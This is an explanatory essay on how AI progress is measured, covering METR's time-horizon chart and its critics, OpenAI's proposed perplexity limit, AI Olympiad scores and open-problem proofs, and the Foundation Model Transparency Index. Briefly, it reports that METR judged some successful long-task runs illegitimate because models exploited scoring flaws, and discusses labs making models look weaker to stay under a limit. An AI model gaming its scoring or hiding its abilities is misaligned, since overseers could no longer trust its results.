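The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with results that a computer can check. To measure how long most of the tasks take people, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and has them work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, that is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. For the remaining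 tasks, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each model tries every task six times.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. In simplified form, the chance P is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and k = 1 fits these results exactly and also gives predictions for other lengths.

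| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 32 hours | 6% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example is 30 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 80% horizons of recent models at roughly a quarter to a tenth of their 50% horizons.

Results on individual tasks are less regular than the curve. METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed around a third, always failed around a third, and sometimes completed the rest.

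### The trend and the top of the scale

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks, increasing the total from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. After the revision, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the first GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, though neither model had changed. Lower results for older models and higher results for newer ones made recent progress look faster.

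| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row uses the old results for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

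By early 2026, the best models were completing too many of METR's tasks for it to measure their time horizons precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers also judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate. A run can be illegitimate if, for example, the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring instead of doing the work.

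In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

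### Headlines, forecasts and system cards

The chart had reached the Financial Times by 2025, as *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical article in Gary Marcus's newsletter, noted at the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) called it the most famous chart in AI and warned that it might soon be obsolete. MIT Technology Review covered the November update on the day it came out. METR has no model to sell, so this coverage is better evidence of recognition than news stories that repeat a lab's launch table.

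METR's figures have sometimes changed as they were repeated. Newsroom America, summarising the MIT Technology Review article, wrote that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models released since 2023.

Forecasters rely on the chart even more than journalists do. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, drew on it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the longest horizon then measured, about five hours, and guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, treated tenfold growth a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away,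 though it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to estimate when models will handle tasks that take a skilled person a week, a month or a year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and presents the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when software products will be replaced.

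Labs use METR's findings mainly as evidence about risk. Anthropic published METR's assessments in the system cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. METR did this work unpaid and wrote the first drafts, which Anthropic could review and edit. The main concern was whether a model could take over AI research and development, which might let AI improve itself faster than people could supervise. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

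In a system card, strong results are a warning, and a finding that the model still falls short helps to justify releasing it. A long time horizon would also make a good advertisement, since it suggests the model can do a day's work. But when OpenAI mentioned METR's original tasks in November 2026, it reported that its models did worse on real work from its own employees than on those tasks.

### Why a long horizon doesn't mean long unattended work

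The hours in METR's time horizon describe how difficult a task is for people. Many readers instead take a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), for example, describes METR's founder as having set out to measure "how long AI systems could work on their own". METR rejects this reading on its website. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a model four times as fast would finish a two-hour task in 30 minutes.

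A model can also run for a very long time without showing a long time horizon. If it solves 1,000 separate mathematics problems that each take a person an hour, METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The long tasks METR has in mind can't be split up this way. In debugging a complex program, for instance, each repair may reveal a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the previous ones.

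An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day. METR's paid testers come to each task with no background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might need far less than eight hours for the same task, so the horizon would be shorter if METR measured it in that employee's time. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, and a lot of work that a computer can't score. The journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote a guide to misunderstandings like this one, quotes Sydney Von Arx, then on METR's technical staff, as telling MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph".

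### Objections and METR's answers

A success rate of 50% suits a programmer who checks every result and keeps the good ones. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also from Marcus's newsletter, objects that a system whose output goes straight to customers may need 95% to 99.9%. On the simplified curve with k = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a 95% horizon of about 51 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has. If so, they would remain a small fraction of the 50% horizon even as both rose.

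Critics have also examined the human completion times. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if every human time were twice as long, a rise from one hour to four would become a rise from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings. But METR's own revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, so the trend seems to depend more on which tasks METR chooses than on how accurately it times them.

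Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's is about an hour. Most of this fifteenfold increase falls within the range where difficulty barely changes, so it probably exaggerates the improvement.

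The choice of tasks also matters because labs train their models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, largely cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. The post argues that labs have commercial reasons to train on this kind of work, and that gains on it may therefore not extend to other work. It doesn't accuse them of training for the chart. METR has since added tasks and keeps some of them private, but its time-horizon suite still favours work that a computer can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks, also works best on such work.

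Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about real work inside the companies. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam reconstructed the 26.7-hour figure from models' scores on a broader index, and METR never measured it. Naam also discusses the objection that some workplace tasks may be impossible. If 15% were, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. In the example above, that would cut the 80% horizon from 30 minutes to 7.5. This fourfold reduction matters, but it is far smaller than a factor of 133. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real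 work. In its follow-up work, models did substantially worse when METR judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### OpenAI proposes perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing labs by perplexity, which involves no tasks. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next fragment of a text after pretraining, the first stage of training. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct fragments. If those were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely fragments. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

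OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, these figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1.

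Pachocki wanted labs to adopt common limits and not to pass the first one until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had hurt its competitive position. Neither essay provided for outside checks.

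Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because a lab could get around a limit on computing power by training more efficiently.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each lab measures loss on its own code, so the labs' figures aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

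A limit would also give a lab a reason to make its model look worse than it is, the opposite of the incentive on a leaderboard. For example, the lab could exclude from pretraining the kind of code on which it measures loss, then teach the model to program during reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' models behaved the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially once labs had moved their effort out of pretraining.

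The choice of measure would therefore change what labs work on, and the change would depend on whether they were trying to raise a score or stay under a limit.

| Measure | Research it favours if labs compete on it | Research it favours if it is a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Larger training runs | More efficient training |
| Perplexity | Better pretraining | Reinforcement learning and other later training |
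| METR's time horizon | Reinforcement learning on software tasks with checkable answers | Abilities that the tasks don't cover, such as research judgement |

Kaplan warned that heavier use of reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", because this training rewards models for high-scoring results. A perplexity limit would also do less harm to a lab that already relied on reinforcement learning than to one whose strength was pretraining. Limits on research judgement would relate more directly to the risk that METR's system-card assessments address, but Matt Putz, who worked on METR's November update, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

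## The Mathematical Olympiad and famous open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students that began in 1959. Most people already have some idea of what a gold medal in an international contest means, whereas METR had to explain what a time horizon was. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In 2026 labs moved on to problems that no mathematician had solved, some of them famous for more than a century.

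### How the Olympiad works

Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. They get six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), spread over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. A correct answer alone earns few points, because contestants have to prove it, and markers called coordinators deduct points for gaps in the argument. About half the contestants win a medal and roughly 8% win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

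In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-level result. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then took two to three days.

### Two gold-level scores in July 2025

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points. Their models read the problems in ordinary English, solved the first five and failed the sixth.

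| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Official entry | No | Yes |
| Who graded the proofs | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators, using the same criteria as for students |
| Conditions, as each lab described them | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, no tools or internet | The 4.5-hour time limit; the model had a collection of worked solutions and some general hints |

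*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI published its result just after the students' closing ceremony. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had held off because the IMO's board originally asked labs to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause. Willison quotes this alongside a reply from OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said his company had spoken to a board member before publishing. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reports that Brown also said OpenAI had turned down an invitation to a formal-language version of the contest.

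In June, before the contest, Joseph Myers set out two conditions on a Lean community (2025) forum. He said that coordinators who had marked the students' work on the same problems should mark the AI's, and that a model that made many attempts should itself choose which to submit. Google met the first condition and OpenAI didn't. This mattered less than it might have, because both labs published their solutions. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* who read some of each lab's solutions thought they were complete, though OpenAI's were in strangely clipped language.

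Official grading couldn't establish how a model had produced its proofs. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power was used, whether humans helped and whether the result could be repeated. The Sizzle, an Australian newsletter, printed his statement and a warning from the mathematician Terence Tao against making simple comparisons between models when teams had chosen their own test conditions. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Labs often have a model write many solutions and pick the best, which she compared to letting several students work separately and hand in one paper.

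The problems also limited what anyone could learn from the results. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which put a medium-hard problem at about 30. The five problems the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest that May, and Google's 2024 system had solved one rated 40. The models had therefore shown little new ability, though Epoch AI credited them with reliability because each had submitted five proofs without a logical gap.

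Even that evidence is weak. A model with a 55% chance of solving each of five such problems would still solve all five about one time in 20. The IMO said that companies had tested models on the problems privately, and a lab with a poor score had no reason to announce it. The score of 35 points was also only just enough for a gold medal.

The news agency AFP focused instead on the five students who had scored 42. Its story ran in Free Malaysia Today as *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

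That headline was out of date within a year. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) announced perfect scores on that year's problems, which only seven of the 666 human contestants had matched. According to Xiaohongshu's account in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the organisers gave companies the problems after the students had finished, set a time limit, banned human intervention and received the solutions for grading. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company's model was the lightest of a family of three. Deedy Das, an investor, then gave the problems to four other models and reported the full 42 points for each. He ran the test informally and posted it on LinkedIn, but it suggests that the Olympiad was saturated.

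### From contests to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a good student can find one in an afternoon. Nobody has solved an open problem, so its solution can't be in a model's training data. The Washington Post described how AI solved an 80-year-old puzzle for which the mathematician Paul Erdős had offered $500. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

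On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups, each group covering one result. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break the results down, and their percentages imply roughly these totals:

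| | Number | Share of the 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results with a complete computer-checked proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Most of the remaining results solve special cases of a problem. On average, each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

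On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge posted the proof as computer code instead of a written paper. It took up more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified the proof as correct.

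### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The author writes every step in a formal language, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier steps. Riehl gives the example of a letter from a stranger that claims to prove a theorem. A mathematician would normally spend hours checking the argument, but if the stranger had written it for a proof assistant, the mathematician would only need to understand what the theorem states.

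The choice of questions, the number of attempts and contamination can all distort a benchmark score, but none of them affects whether a proof is valid. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude would still be valid if Claude had failed many times first, or if Anthropic had hidden those failures. It also wouldn't matter that the prover works for the company that sells the model, because anyone with enough computing power could rerun the check. Few AI products let buyers verify the work without redoing it.

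People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, if someone translating the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes left out "above 2", Lean would accept a disproof, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. The original question would remain open. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The check is easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement takes a few lines, however long a proof might be.

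The proof is much weaker evidence of how reliable Claude is. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could produce the same proof as one that succeeds every time. Alpöge, an expert, also worked with the model, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone or for a less skilled user.

OpenAI's October release is more informative here because the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. But the success rate of about 9% depends heavily on which problems were chosen, and Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%. The figure also doesn't describe performance on ordinary work, since the set contained only problems that experts had failed to solve.

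How often a model presents a wrong answer as a right one matters more for everyday use. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, together 4.6% of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. But readers had hardly begun to check the papers, so the final share could well be higher. An engineer who asks a model for a calculation usually gets no formal proof with it and has no world expert to check it.

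### Why FrontierMath got less attention

FrontierMath also tests very hard mathematics, but it had no medal and no history outside AI, so readers need some explanation to know whether 25% is a good score. OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the benchmark also made it harder to trust. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found that OpenAI's o3 solved about 10% of the problems, while OpenAI had reported more than 25% the previous December. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, since a lab may give a model more computing time than an outside tester does, or test a different version.

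TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* cited this discrepancy as a reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to grade itself. Its main story was the Olympiad, with FrontierMath as background. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) also focused on the contest and the rivalry between the two companies. These articles fit the idea that journalists prefer a test their readers already respect, though they are only a few examples and not a count of coverage.

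With open problems, the press could also ask mathematicians how important a result was. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, opened with Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that a human who found one of the proofs in the October release would get "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

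Reporters were more cautious about the Riemann hypothesis. Harrison Dupré's article, published on the day of the announcement, correctly treated the proof as unconfirmed. But TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still used the word "may" on 23 November, two days after the certification. The headline also said that humans could not read the proof.

### The Fields medallists' objection

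By then many mathematicians had objected to this use of famous problems, whether or not the proofs were right. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) noted in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems.

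The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them was always only a proxy for understanding. When people solved a famous problem, they usually needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and put into textbooks. Companies that treat the solution as a benchmark can skip all of that. The signatories complain that rushed announcements leave no time to explain the method or credit earlier work, and they fear that mass-produced answers will take away problems on which students learn to do research.

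This is a form of Goodhart's law, but the possible harm is unusual. A lab that trains for a coding benchmark may make the benchmark a less reliable measure, whereas the medallists think that labs racing to solve open problems may damage mathematics itself.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, publicly explained why he had not signed. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) included a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages written by many people, more than any one mathematician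 can fully absorb. He thinks mathematicians can interpret AI proofs together, as they have with human ones.

That answers the complaint about unreadable proofs better than the complaint about students and credit. Someone has to interpret the proofs, and a company that has already announced its success gains little by paying for that work.

OpenAI did change how it published. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had set up procedures for corrections and citations, and would improve the explanations in future papers. The group had issued public recommendations on 29 September, so the declaration may have been only one source of pressure. The declaration didn't stop the release, which came 25 days later. OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten of the results.

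### How expert expectations changed

The Olympiad scores persuaded few mathematicians that AI was about to do research. In July 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the scores immensely impressive, but he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on a problem, while good research takes months or years. Riehl wrote the following month that she still wasn't worried. She cited Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal and been no help to the researchers there.

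Thirteen months after Riehl's article, 25 of the most honoured mathematicians wrote that AI could solve major problems in many areas. Open problems had evidently changed expert opinion in a way that the contest had not. None of these statements gives a date or a probability, so they don't show how much any one forecaster's view changed. Litt had also conceded that some of the obstacles might disappear soon, and Alpöge released his proof 16 months later.

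## Company report cards on transparency and safety

Two indexes grade AI companies rather than their models. Buyers can't learn from a proof or a benchmark score whether a company looks for dangers before releasing a model, and regulators can't learn from one what data the company used. Researchers from Stanford and several other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model on which other products, such as chatbots, are built.) The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technologies, has published the AI Safety Index since late 2024.

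### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The Transparency Index scores a company out of 100, with one point for each "yes" to 100 questions about what the company discloses. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), said that it aimed to encourage developers to share more information and that later editions would adjust the questions as the field changed.

In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what goes into a model, including data, computing power and the people who write or label examples. Another 30 cover the model and its testing, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. One question is whether the company measures and reports contamination, the overlap between its training data and its test questions. None of the 13 companies did so, although 12 published test results.

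The index weights every item equally, so publishing a model's terms of use, which all 13 companies did, counts as much as publishing what the model cost to build, which only IBM and Writer did. It also rewards disclosure regardless of what is disclosed, so a company that reports bad results on a risk test earns the same credit as one that reports good results.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to write reports that answer all the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the current procedure. A company gets about four weeks to write its report. Two researchers then score every answer separately (they agreed on 89.4% of them in 2025) and settle their differences by discussion. The company sees the scores and can dispute them or supply more information, which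 raised scores by 9.7 points on average and by 19 for the Israeli company AI21 Labs. In 2025 the team wrote the reports for six companies that hadn't sent one, including Anthropic. The team used a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude to help, but people checked everything it found.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 (Amazon) | 54 (Meta) |
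| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 (Adept) | 85 (Hugging Face, ServiceNow and partners) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) | 95 (IBM) |

The averages suggest that companies became much more open in 2024 and much less open in 2025. Both changes look smaller on closer inspection.

### The rise of 2024

The researchers used the same 100 questions and scoring standard in 2024 as in 2023, so easier questions can't explain the 21-point rise, but they changed how they collected information and which companies they included. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), 14 of the 19 developers they approached sent reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. The average report contained new information on 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The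 remaining seven points of the rise could come from information companies had published since the 2023 index, public facts the researchers missed that year, or the different mix of companies.

All eight developers that took part in both editions improved their scores, by 19 points on average. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 and published its first model card (a short document describing a model), for Jurassic-2. Amazon rose from 12 to 41. OpenAI gained one point, for explaining that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. The Hugging Face group's 32-point gain is harder to interpret, because the two editions scored different models built with different partners.

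Some of the new points came from developers clarifying their practices. Scores on the treatment of data workers improved a great deal, largely because more developers in the 2024 edition said they used no outside workers for data work. This disclosure is useful, but it did not improve anyone's working conditions.

Companies made most of the new disclosures in reports that the researchers had requested for the index, but the index may not have been their only motive. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had been asking how transparent their products were.

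Bommasani and colleagues also compared companies named in an earlier edition with new ones, as researchers had done after Gender Shades. The eight returning developers averaged 58 and the six newcomers 57.5. The gap would probably have been wider if bad scores in 2023 had pushed companies to become more open. The request for a report seems to have mattered more than embarrassment over the earlier scores. The comparison is weak, though, because the newcomers have no 2023 scores, and four of the six released their models for anyone to download, which usually goes with a higher score.

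### The fall of 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* announced the next edition's results. The average score had dropped by 17 points, but the set of companies had also changed. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 63 points, while the four that joined, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The published scores allow a fairer comparison between the companies that appear in both editions.

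| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own report both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The change matters because a company can include unpublished facts in its own report, whereas the researchers can only use public information. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap reflects differences between the companies rather than who wrote the reports. On six questions that depend on something public, such as a change log, companies that wrote their own reports still averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5.

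Even the figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged. Another 36 were adapted from older questions, and 55 were new. Several became stricter, so a company that could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation" now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Others became easier to satisfy. For example, a company that lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud supplier used, now earns the point if it admits this and names the supplier.

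A fall of 1.9 points in the average, on a largely different set of questions, is therefore no evidence that these seven companies became more secretive as a group. The average changed little because large gains and losses offset each other. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Meta lost 29, OpenAI lost 14, and the other three each lost between two and nine.

Individual answers provide better evidence about conduct. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named nobody. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4. All three companies withheld kinds of information they had previously disclosed. Wan and colleagues present these cases as examples, but don't count how many disclosures disappeared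 and how many appeared. Their Mistral example is also different, because the company lost a point when its newer flagship model, unlike the older one, was not available to download.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the developers the team contacted agreed to send a report, down from 74% the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Apparently, companies didn't expect refusing to do them much harm.

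Companies that responded often explained why they withheld particular information. Anthropic said the information requested in 27 of the 100 questions was proprietary. Google argued that precise figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. That concern is reasonable for some questions, but IBM answered every question about computing power and training data.

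### Who benefits from a high transparency score

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. IBM mainly sells to businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. Amazon, the fourth company of this type, scored 39. The four averaged 68 points, against 29 for the other nine. All four had written their own reports, which helps a company's score, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had also written theirs and averaged only 36.

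Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information than consumers do. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may want to know whether the training data was legally obtained, which someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday probably won't ask. This fits what developers said about customer requests in 2024, though four companies are too few to confirm it.

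The large labs Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but see little reward for ranking near the top.

IBM clearly prepared for the assessment. Almost all its answers follow the format of the sample answers the researchers had sent out. Such preparation is less worrying here than it would be with a coding benchmark, because companies gain points by publishing information. Even a company that works only for the score informs the public, at least about the 100 items on the list.

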